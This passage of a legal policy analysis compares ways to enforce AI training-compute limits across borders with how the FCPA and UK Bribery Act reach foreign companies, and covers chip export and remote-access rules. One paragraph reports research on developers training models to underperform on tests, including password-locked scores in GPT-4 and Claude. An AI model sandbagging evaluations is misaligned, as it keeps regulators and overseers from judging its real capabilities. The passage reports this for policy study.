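|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Report and get approval first | Scher and colleagues | Proposal |
| 10²³ | No further training of existing models | Scher and colleagues | Proposal |
| 10²³ | Joint laboratory only | Bilge | Proposal |
| 10²⁴ | No training | Scher and colleagues | Proposal |
| 10²⁴ | Joint laboratory only | Miotti and Wasil | Proposal |
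| 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | EU AI Act | Law in force |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No training | Bilge | Proposal |
| 10²⁶ | Safety plans and duty of care | SB 1047 | Vetoed |

These differences can prevent extradition. If country A bans training above 10²⁴ and country C bans it above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ is a crime only in A, and C has grounds to refuse extradition. Countries would need to agree on how to count computing power as well as on the threshold, because two countries with the same threshold could otherwise reach different answers about the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate training data, or the part of a run that failed and had to be repeated.

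The threshold would also have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in about two years a developer could use 10²³ calculations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ to train today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets its technical body adjust the thresholds. A treaty that makes crossing the threshold a crime would have to give developers and national courts clear notice of each change.

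Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better than earlier models largely because it used more computing power after training to work through each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

Under the draft treaty, the developer's lawyers would argue that the split run was two runs, each below 10²⁴. Prosecutors would reply that if the work in B continued the original training, there was one run of 1.8 × 10²⁴, and if it was further training of an existing model, it exceeded the lower limit of 10²³. The prosecutors have the better argument, but the draft doesn't state explicitly that computation is added up across the stages of a run. The EU AI Act does, since its threshold refers to the "cumulative amount of computation"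 used for training.

Even with better wording, A would not know what happened in B. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how developers might stay under the EU threshold without breaking the letter of the law. A developer could train a small model to imitate a large one, or spread training over so many machines that it could plausibly claim not to know the total. Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses. They had little evidence of companies doing this in response to the Act, which no court had yet interpreted.

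The FCPA's definition of knowledge would help against the second trick. A developer aware of a high probability that its total exceeded the limit would count as knowing it, however many machines it used. The draft treaty also tries to prevent such cases by forbidding countries from scattering chips to avoid monitoring. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also restricts research into distributed training.

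### Defining the offence by the size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. In their sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and lawmakers find spending easier to follow than training methods. The law could also cover risks that no model threshold captures, such as poor protection against theft or sabotage by employees.

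A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, as in banking. There are also so few frontier developers that such splitting would be easy to notice.

In the split run, this approach deals well with the subsidiary in B, because the law covers the whole group wherever it trains if its combined spending exceeds $1 billion. But size can only determine who has to obey the rules, and a developer commits an offence only by breaking one.

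A spending limit is also a poor match for a ban as strict as the one in the draft treaty. By the draft's figures, 1,600 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a week. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost around $840,000, less than a thousandth of the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

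### Defining the offence by breach of duties

The fourth option, which is closest to the FCPA's accounting rules, is to require developers to report large training runs, test their models and keep accurate records, and to punish them if they don't. The EU AI Act already requires some of this. Developers of the general-purpose models it classes as riskiest have to notify the European Commission, document their work and meet security requirements.

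This approach works best against the split run. Suppose A's law requires the developer to state the total compute it plans to use on a model, including any training abroad. If the developer reports only the first half, it has filed a false report in A, where its staff and files are. Prosecutors can charge it without persuading B that the training itself was a crime. If it reports the whole plan, A finds out before the second half begins. Because the draft treaty's limit for reporting is a hundred times lower than its limit for the ban, the duty would still apply if the developer shrank the whole run to just under 10²⁴.

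Extradition may be easier if the offence is filing a false report rather than failing to file one. Most countries punish people who forge documents or lie to the authorities, so a foreign court could find a matching offence in its own law. Either offence would normally have to carry a prison sentence to support extradition, and the EU AI Act relies mainly on fines, of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

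Yew and colleagues expect some developers to still cheat on the tests, by choosing ones that make their models look weak or by training a model to underperform. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude showed that developers can make a model's test score depend on a secret password. Yew and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only during tests.

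A duty to report dangerous runs doesn't forbid them, so an honest developer could describe one in full and then carry it out. A country that wants to stop such runs also needs a ban. Compute is the most workable basis for that ban, despite its faults, because prosecutors can measure it before anyone gets hurt. Reporting duties would give prosecutors a second charge when half of the evidence is in another country. A developer's size is more useful for deciding whether it needs constant supervision.

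### The company or its staff

The FCPA applies to companies and to the people who work for them. Individuals face up to five years in prison for bribery, and the company is not allowed to pay their fines. Personal liability matters because a company can't go to prison and, according to the lawyer's essay, may treat fines as a cost of doing business. But an executive can avoid arrest in one country by staying in another.

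In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce looks to the International Criminal Court (ICC) for a model. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and Pearce considers it the leading example of international enforcement against anyone other than a state. Pearce is particularly worried that a company could develop AI unlawfully in one country and profit from it in another.

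Two of the ICC's rules could carry over to AI. Under complementarity, national courts have the first chance to try a case, and the ICC steps in only if they are unwilling or unable. That would let B deal with its own developers first. The ICC's members also have to cooperate with its investigations, which would be useful when the data centre, the staff and the company are in three different countries.

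Pearce acknowledges the limits of the comparison. The ICC tries only individuals, while an AI treaty would mostly concern companies. The crimes the ICC tries are far graver than exceeding a training limit, and governments are unlikely to put AI under an international criminal court. Pearce suggests a more modest system of penalties, like the EU AI Act's. The ICC also has no police and depends on states to make arrests, so it faces the same problem as a national prosecutor when a state refuses.

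The earlier version of the draft treaty goes further and would oblige each country to penalise researchers and organisations that do forbidden research. A note to it suggests that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Prosecutors would struggle to prove such a charge, because most researchers trying to build superintelligence believe their work will benefit people.

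Less dramatic charges could still have an effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and employers all over the world value them. Even if B never hands anyone over, someone wanted in A could not safely travel to any other country that might extradite them, which would limit where they could work.

The lawyer's essay proposes strict liability, meaning that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness. That is reasonable for fines against companies, which have the resources to check their own totals. It would be harsh on an engineer who had no way of knowing that a run was illegal, and foreign courts might refuse to extradite on that basis. The FCPA's accounting rules divide liability better, making companies civilly liable whatever they intended and people criminally liable only if they acted knowingly.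 Under these rules, the executive who planned both halves of the split run could go to prison. An engineer in B who continued training a model without knowing where it came from could be imprisoned only if they had realised that it was probably the second half of a forbidden run.

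## How bribery law reaches foreign companies

Most countries apply their foreign bribery laws only to their own citizens and companies, according to Brewster. The United States and Britain also prosecute foreign companies that have a connection with them, such as a stock listing or a local office. Lawyers call this connection a jurisdictional hook.

The legal basis for jurisdiction matters for AI because a country that can punish only its own companies gives them a reason to register abroad. If country A's training ban covered only companies registered in A, a developer could escape it by moving its legal seat to another country. Bribery law has several bases for jurisdiction that are harder to avoid, and American judges have ruled on how far some of them extend.

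### The FCPA's three groups of defendants

The FCPA's bribery offence covers American people and companies (the statute calls them "domestic concerns"), issuers, and anyone else who acts on American soil.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Further link that prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic concerns | American citizens and residents, and companies organised or mainly based in the United States | None for what American citizens and companies do abroad |
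| Issuers | Companies with securities listed in the United States or a duty to file reports with the SEC | For companies organised under foreign law, use of the mail or interstate commerce |
| Everyone else | Foreign people and companies outside the other groups | An act that furthers the bribe while in the United States |

Officers, directors, employees and agents of an American company or an issuer can also be guilty, whatever their nationality, as can shareholders acting on its behalf. A foreign subsidiary of an American company does not count as American, but prosecutors can charge it if it acted as its parent's agent.

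Since 1998, the statute has also covered other foreign companies and individuals who act on American soil to further a bribe. Before then, an unlisted foreign company could plan a bribe in New York without breaking the law. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of an American energy company and an unlisted European one, EuroCo, that bid together for a refinery. Their executives meet in New York and hire a consultant who will pass part of his commission to officials at the oil ministry. The meetings are enough for the statute to cover EuroCo. If the executives had met in Paris instead, prosecutors would have needed some other act on American soil, or proof that EuroCo was the American company's agent.

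### A listing plus an email

Unlike an American company, an issuer organised under foreign law is liable for a bribe paid abroad only if someone used the mail or another means of interstate commerce to further it, as International Trade Compliance Update's *Inside the FCPA* (2013) explains. The statute defines interstate commerce to include communication between a foreign country and any American state. The Department of Justice counts any phone call, text message or email sent from, to or through the United States, and any payment that uses the American banking system.

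Suppose a Spanish construction company with shares listed in New York bribes a minister in Angola, and nobody involved ever visits the United States. If the company pays in dollars, the money will probably pass through a New York bank, and that transfer provides the link to the United States that the law requires. If it pays in euros but its staff discuss the bribe in an email that passes through a server in Virginia, the Justice Department would treat the email as a sufficient link.

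A listed company almost always has the extra link, because nearly every large international deal involves a dollar payment or an email that passes through the United States. In practice, whether prosecutors can bring a case therefore depends on the listing.

### Why listings mattered most

Brewster considers the rule on issuers critical because it gives the United States jurisdiction over most of the world's major multinationals. The Department of Justice counted 923 foreign companies registered with the SEC at the end of 2015. The oil company BP, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, have securities listed on American exchanges, as do more than 280 Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Many of these companies keep their main listing at home and add an American one because American investors have so much capital.

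Foreign companies have paid a large share of the penalties under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). *The Case for Compliance* (Braamskamp, Blake and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's client briefing, reports that roughly 40 percent of FCPA defendants are foreign. Foreign companies paid six of the ten largest fines, and European companies paid four of the five largest.

A listing also exposes a foreign company to the FCPA's accounting rules, which apply only to issuers. Prosecutors can charge a company with keeping false records without showing that an email or dollar transfer passed through the United States. A listed company can't easily escape the FCPA by leaving the exchange, because it would lose investors and still be liable for bribes it had already paid.

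Companies can avoid this basis for jurisdiction by not listing in the United States. If a family-owned or state-owned company raises its money elsewhere, prosecutors have to show that it acted on American soil or find another charge.

### The presumption against applying statutes abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case, and held that the main fraud rule covers only securities listed on an American exchange and other securities bought or sold in the United States. *The Dodd-Frank Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Provision* (Painter, 2014) explains that the ruling blocked lawsuits by foreign investors against foreign defendants over securities bought outside the country. Congress responded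 within weeks by giving courts jurisdiction over some similar cases if the SEC or the Department of Justice brings them.

The presumption does little to help a listed company that bribes a foreign official, because Congress plainly wrote the FCPA to cover bribes paid abroad. It matters more when prosecutors charge someone outside the categories of people the statute lists. They did this to Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive who worked in Paris for a British subsidiary of the French engineering group Alstom.

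### The Hoskins rulings

Alstom's American subsidiary hired two consultants to bribe Indonesian officials to help it win a $118 million power contract. Hoskins was allegedly responsible for approving the consultants, as Judge Pooler recounts in the 2022 appeal ruling. He was not American, did not work for the American subsidiary and had not acted in the United States. Prosecutors therefore argued that he had conspired with people the FCPA covered and had helped them.

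In 2018 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and Connecticut, rejected that theory, relying partly on the presumption. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Hoskins II*, the court reasoned that someone who could not commit the offence directly could not commit it as a conspirator or accomplice either. A foreigner acting abroad could be guilty only as an agent, employee, officer, director or shareholder of an American company or an issuer.

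Prosecutors then tried to prove that Hoskins had been the American subsidiary's agent. Kramer Levin's *United States v. Hoskins* describes some of their evidence. The subsidiary's staff had told Hoskins to finalise the deals with both consultants. When he proposed new terms for one consultant, he got the subsidiary's approval before passing them on. The jury convicted him on all seven FCPA counts and four related ones, but the trial judge threw out the FCPA convictions for lack of evidence that he was an agent.

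The Second Circuit agreed in 2022. In the majority's view, Hoskins had worked with and supported the American subsidiary, but it had not controlled him, according to JD Supra's *Second Circuit Affirms FCPA Acquittal*. Judge Raymond Lohier dissented and would have defined an agent more broadly. The narrower definition leaves room for evasion, since a multinational can leave the choice of go-betweens to staff at a foreign affiliate who take no orders from anyone in America.

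The 2018 ruling is the more serious obstacle for prosecutors because it rules out a whole legal theory. The 2022 ruling depended on the evidence, so prosecutors with better proof of control could still win. But other appeals courts are free to disagree with the Second Circuit. The law firm AGG's *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition of "A Resource Guide"* reports that the government's guide to the FCPA treats the 2018 ruling as limited to the Second Circuit.

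Hoskins was still punished for money laundering, a more general offence, after the foreign bribery charges failed. The Second Circuit's *US v Hoskins* (2022) also upheld the trial judge's handling of the four money-laundering counts, so those convictions stood.

An AI law modelled on the FCPA would have the same gap. Suppose a developer in country A gets a sister company's engineers in country B to train a forbidden model. Prosecutors in A might have to prove that the developer controlled those engineers before charging them. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by stating that the law covers accomplices abroad, although B could still refuse to extradite them.

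### Other court rulings and the effect of settlements

de la Torre (2016), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, a student article in a Cornell law journal, discusses three other cases in which foreign individuals challenged American jurisdiction:

- In *United States v. Patel*, the defendant was a British director of an unlisted British company who had allegedly posted an agreement connected with a bribe to the United States. The court dismissed the charges based on that mailing. Posting something *to* the country was not an act *in* it.
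- In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), executives of a Hungarian telecoms company had allegedly bribed Macedonian officials through a Greek go-between. The judge let the case go ahead because the company had a New York listing and the scheme was designed to violate American securities rules.
- In *SEC v. Sharef* (2013), another judge in the same court dismissed the case against Herbert Steffen, a former Siemens executive, for lack of sufficient personal connection with the United States.

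The courts decided the last two cases under the Constitution, which requires a defendant to have at least "minimum contacts" with the country. A company's listing can therefore help bring its executives before an American court, but it does not give the court jurisdiction over everyone who had some part in the bribery.

All the defendants who fought these cases were individuals. Companies usually settle, partly because cooperating lowers their penalty. In de la Torre's view, prosecutors have therefore set the limits of their own territorial jurisdiction almost alone.

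The case against JGC, a Japanese engineering company, shows how far prosecutors went. They accused JGC of bribing Nigerian officials, although it was not an issuer. Its links to the United States were an American joint venture partner and payments between foreign accounts that passed through New York banks. JGC signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2011 and paid $218 million. A court might have accepted the New York payments as acts on American soil, or it might have reasoned as in *Patel* and required more. The argument based on the American partner resembles the conspiracy theory that the Second Circuit rejected in 2018.

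Prosecutors lost on jurisdiction in *Patel*, *Sharef* and the first *Hoskins* appeal, and won in *Straub*. Defendants with the best arguments are the most likely to fight, so prosecutors would not necessarily have lost most of the cases that settled. Still, these losses make the number of foreign companies that paid poor evidence of what the law allows. The broadest claims of jurisdiction led to settlements because the companies had a lot to lose. A company with no American assets, investors or customers would have much less reason to settle, and prosecutors might then have to defend the same claims in court or drop them.

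### Britain and the failure to prevent bribery

The UK Bribery Act 2010 covers any company that carries on a business, or part of one, in Britain, wherever the company is incorporated and whether or not it is listed on a stock market. Braamskamp and colleagues describe the test as a "demonstrable business presence". It is debatable whether companies that sell to British customers from abroad meet that test.

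The Act's most distinctive offence is failing to prevent bribery. A company commits it if someone who provides services on its behalf pays a bribe for its benefit anywhere in the world. The company has a complete defence if it shows it had adequate procedures to stop bribery. Prosecutors don't need jurisdiction over the bribe, because they are punishing the company for its lack of precautions.

Suppose an unlisted Korean shipbuilder has a working sales office in London, and its representative in Ghana bribes a port official. If nothing happened in the United States, the FCPA does not apply. Under the UK Bribery Act, the shipbuilder is liable even if its head office did not know about the bribe, unless it can prove that it took adequate precautions, such as checking the representative's background, training staff and reviewing large commissions.

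This avoids much of the argument about control that decided the Hoskins case. The company is responsible for people who provide services for it, even if they work for an affiliate or for themselves. But the offence applies only to organisations, so it would not have covered Hoskins personally. The defence also gives companies a reason to take precautions, though they may be tempted to produce paperwork that impresses prosecutors but does little to prevent bribery.

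Other countries have adopted similar rules. French law can punish corruption committed abroad by anyone who conducts all or part of their economic activity in France. Britain has since created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions.

### The EU's 2026 directive

*Directive (EU) 2026/1021 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires all EU member states except Denmark to adopt common minimum rules on corruption. It took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and those states have until June 2028 to write most of it into national law.

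Article 18 of the directive requires every participating state to take jurisdiction over corruption committed wholly or partly on its territory, and over corruption by its nationals anywhere. When a national commits the offence abroad, the state can't wait for a complaint from that country before acting.

Other grounds for jurisdiction are optional. A member state may also cover offences committed abroad by people who normally live in that state, against its nationals or residents, or for the benefit of a company established on its territory. The broadest option, which is similar to Britain's rule, covers offences that benefit any company in connection with business done at least partly on the state's territory. A state that adopts one of these options has to tell the European Commission. Because each state can choose, an American or Chinese company could face a broader law in one member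 state than in a neighbouring one.

A&O Shearman's *One Door Closes, Another Opens* (2026) suggests that the directive could reach a company with no physical presence in Europe if its cloud computing touches a member state. This reading is based on a passage in the preamble, which says states should cover offences committed through an information system used on their territory, wherever the technology is based. But the preamble only helps courts interpret the binding articles, and Article 18 doesn't mention information systems. The reading is possible, but nobody can rely on it until states have passed laws implementing the directive and courts have applied them.

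The directive also makes companies liable when poor supervision by a senior manager made the bribery possible. Member states must set the maximum fine for bribery at no less than 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €40 million. Courts can impose less than these amounts, although A&O Shearman describes the 5 percent as a minimum fine. When the fine is based on worldwide revenue, a foreign company can't reduce its exposure by keeping its European business small.

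### Overlapping claims under the Anti-Bribery Convention

Because there are so many grounds for jurisdiction, several countries can usually claim the same case. Brewster gives the example of a French company that raises money in the United States and sells in Britain. If it pays a bribe in a fourth country, all four may be able to prosecute it.

Article 4 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) allows this overlap. It requires each party to cover bribery committed "in whole or in part" on its territory, and the official commentary adds that the physical connection need not be extensive. A party must cover bribery by its nationals abroad only if it already prosecutes them for other crimes committed abroad, and the same principles then apply. Each party must also review whether its jurisdictional rules are effective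 and fix them if they are not.

The United States pushed for the broad territorial rule. During the negotiations, it worried much more that other governments would do nothing than that several would prosecute the same company, so it sought wording that would let a country act on a thin connection. In 1998, Congress relied on Article 4 when it extended the FCPA to foreigners acting on American soil. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The OECD Convention and Extraterritorial FCPA Jurisdiction* (2014) credits the change with giving prosecutors the legal means to expand enforcement. Its claim that the amendment brought the conduct of anyone anywhere in the world under American jurisdiction is overstated, because the statute still requires an act in the United States.

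Parties with competing claims must consult if one of them asks, but neither has to give up its claim. A 2021 OECD recommendation encourages them to coordinate early and to consider the risk of prosecuting the same defendant twice, as LexBlog's *Key Takeaways from the OECD 2021 Recommendation on Foreign Bribery* (2022) explains. EU states have a firmer duty under the new directive to cooperate in deciding which of them will conduct the case, and they can refer the question to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

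A ranking of jurisdictions would be tidier and would protect companies from paying twice, but a home country that always came first could claim a case and then let it drop. The danger would be greater in an AI treaty. If the country where the training took place had priority, a permissive jurisdiction could protect any developer that moved there by opening an investigation and never finishing it.

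### The charge of legal imperialism

Critics object that the United States uses these grounds for jurisdiction to impose its rules on the rest of the world. The title of legal scholar Kevin Davis's 2019 book, *Between Impunity and Imperialism*, describes the dilemma. De la Torre argues that a payment can be a gift in one society and a bribe in another, and that American prosecutors apply their own definition to conduct with only a slight connection to the United States. He wants courts to weigh that connection against the interests of other countries, the expectations of the people involved and the risk of conflict with foreign law.

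The cultural part of this argument is weak. Nearly every country bans bribing its own officials, and a $5 million payment to a minister through a shell company rarely reflects a local custom. The FCPA also has a defence for payments that the official's country permits in its written law.

The complaint about power is more serious. American prosecutors decide which foreign companies to pursue and how much they should pay, but foreign voters can't remove them and foreign courts can't overrule them. The country whose officials took the bribes may have wanted to handle the case differently, or to receive the money. The size of the fines on European companies also raises suspicion of bias, but those companies may have paid larger bribes, or their own governments may have been less willing to punish them.

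Defenders of the system reply that other governments agreed to it. The parties to the Convention accepted broad territorial jurisdiction and chose not to rank competing claims. As a party, Japan had limited grounds to complain about the principle behind the JGC case, even if the case stretched that principle. This reply has less force for countries outside the Convention, such as China and Nigeria. A Chinese company that listed in New York at least chose to enter the American market, but Nigeria made no comparable choice when American prosecutors pursued bribes paid to its officials.

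The other defence of broad jurisdiction is that it holds rival companies to the same standard, so companies whose governments punish bribery don't lose contracts to foreign competitors that bribe. That defence depends on prosecutors treating domestic and foreign companies alike. The American enforcement guidelines of June 2025 give priority to bribery that harms American companies, which makes it harder to present the FCPA as a neutral rule. The guidelines don't narrow the statute's jurisdiction, but they give foreign governments more reason to see a prosecution as trade policy and to withhold their help.

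A country that acted alone to punish AI training abroad would face the same charge with a weaker defence. It could not point to a treaty in which other governments had accepted its jurisdiction, or even to general agreement that the training was wrong. It could argue that a dangerous model threatens its own people, a more direct interest than the United States usually has in a bribe paid in Nigeria.

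## Legal connections that could reach an AI developer abroad

The connections that bribery law uses to establish jurisdiction fit AI developers unevenly. Some important developers have no American stock listing, but most of those train on chips that American law controls. Several useful connections already exist in laws with other purposes, such as protecting investors or keeping technology from China. None of these laws bans training a dangerous model as such, so a government that wanted to punish the training would need a new statute.

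### Stock listings

An AI law could copy the FCPA and cover every company with securities listed in the United States, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Michigan Public, August 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and by November Anthropic had filed an amended registration statement for its flotation with the SEC. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax floated in Hong Kong in January 2026, so a rule based on US listings would not cover them.

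A US stock listing already gives the SEC some power over training abroad. Suppose a developer listed in New York tells investors that it has stopped work on self-improving models, while its laboratory in Abu Dhabi continues it. The claim could be securities fraud if it mattered to investors. The FCPA's record-keeping rules would add little, because they don't cover training runs. A developer that told investors the truth would break neither the fraud rules nor the record-keeping rules. To forbid the training, Congress would have to set a limit for issuers and state plainly that it applies worldwide.

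A dispute over audits suggests how much pressure the threat of delisting can exert. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to remove foreign companies from American exchanges if their governments kept American inspectors away from their auditors. China had resisted such inspections for years but agreed to them in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator reported that it had full access. But that same August, five Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They could manage without American investors, as could an AI laboratory backed by a government.

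Developers can avoid this connection for a long time by staying private, as OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums before either had sold a share on an exchange. The statute would also have to cover unlisted affiliates and their staff to avoid the gap that the Hoskins rulings exposed in the FCPA.

### Sales in a market

The EU AI Act, which is in force, covers foreign developers mainly on the basis of sales. Under Article 2, it applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It also applies to foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A Californian company with EU customers but no EU office therefore has to comply.

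Under the EU AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the European Commission, so officials have someone inside the EU to deal with. But the representative may have few assets of its own, and it has to resign if it believes the developer is breaking the Act.

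The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a developer with €10 billion in revenue would be €300 million. The Act's 7 percent maximum is for banned uses of AI. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delaying the separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

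The Act has a large gap as a check on dangerous training, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A developer could sell a modest model to Europeans and train a far more dangerous one abroad for its own use, and the Act would cover only the modest one. A developer could also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta built versions of its Llama 3.2 model that can read images but withheld them from Europe, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

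A new statute could close the gap by making market access depend on everything a developer trains. For instance, the EU could bar from its market any company that had exceeded a training limit anywhere, even on a model it never offered to Europeans. Other governments would probably object to that as a trade barrier, and the EU would first have to find out about the training.

### Harmful effects inside a country

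A country could also claim jurisdiction because a foreign model might hurt its people. American courts have long used similar reasoning against foreign cartels that raise prices in the United States.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggested in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that a British AI law should apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Under their proposal, Britain would accept assurances from trustworthy foreign regulators where it could and keep the power to act directly in emergencies.

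A developer could not avoid this hook by leaving the London market or refusing British investors. But the hook gives Britain only a legal claim. If the developer has no money, staff or customers in Britain, a court there can fine it but has nothing to seize. The wording would also be hard to use in a criminal case, since prosecutors would have to prove how much harm a model *could* do. It would work better as grounds for demanding information or blocking access to a model than as the definition of a crime.

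### Nationality of staff and investors

American law already restricts what Americans may do for foreign technology companies, though mostly in connection with China. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips there. Within days, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. This took no arrests, because people who want to keep living in the United States have good reason to obey its laws while they work abroad.

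Congress could forbid Americans to work on AI training runs above a set limit in any country. The ban would resemble the FCPA's rule for American citizens. It would hurt a laboratory that depended on American researchers, but one that could hire enough people from other countries would get around it.

The investor rules are closer to an AI law because they already set thresholds by training compute. Under a Treasury regulation in force since January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological data, the limit is 10²⁴. Americans must notify the Treasury of investments involving models above 10²³. Congress wrote a broader version of these rules into statute in December 2025.

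A US regulation already uses the size of a training run to decide when investors in foreign AI developers have a legal duty. A Chinese company commits no offence by training the model, however, and can still take money from the Gulf or its own government. The regulation also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, which makes it less useful against a developer listed in Hong Kong.

### Chips and smuggling

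Export law can still apply to goods after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need a licence. Its rules can cover a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used American technology. They can also cover a sale between two foreign companies, even if neither has an American listing, office or customer.

Whether a buyer needs a licence also depends on who owns it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, a subsidiary of a company from China or any other country under an American arms embargo needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the subsidiary operates. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the requirement by registering a subsidiary in Malaysia, and would have to move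 the whole group's headquarters.

Licences can also control how chips are used after they are shipped. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy for some chips bound for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. A future licence could similarly, for example, forbid training runs above a set limit or require the chips' owner to admit inspectors, though BIS has adopted neither condition.

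Buyers who can't get a licence may turn to smugglers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want some of the chips in its data centres looked into, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets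 Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export law but said it could not control how chips move through the supply chain.

The United States can punish Nvidia easily, because the company and its shareholders are there. It has much less power over a reseller in Southeast Asia, and almost none over a laboratory in China that already has the chips. Bribery prosecutors face a similar difficulty when a multinational works through a local agent, but the multinational is usually within their reach and wants the contract that the bribe secured. A chip seller may gain nothing from smuggling beyond the original sale, and may not know about it.

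### Remote access to chips

A developer that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

For years American law allowed this. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill would also let BIS penalise violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries'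 Remote Access* (2026). In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the bill but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow.

BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November. A chip seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later and the chips change hands again or change use. Because the rule regulates the sale of chips, BIS can restrict renting without arguing that renting is itself an export.

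"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training to 10²⁴ calculations, which that many chips would reach in about two weeks, based on the treaty's estimates. A limit designed to keep large clusters from Chinese companies could therefore still permit training that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

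Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several other features:

- Linked data centres count as one if they share work and data as a single system. A cloud company can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
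- Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.
- The rule formally removes model weights from the list of controlled technology. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but its successor never enforced that control.

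American police have no power over a data centre outside the United States, but the United States can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from its owner. The threat is useful because the owner will want them in a year or two.

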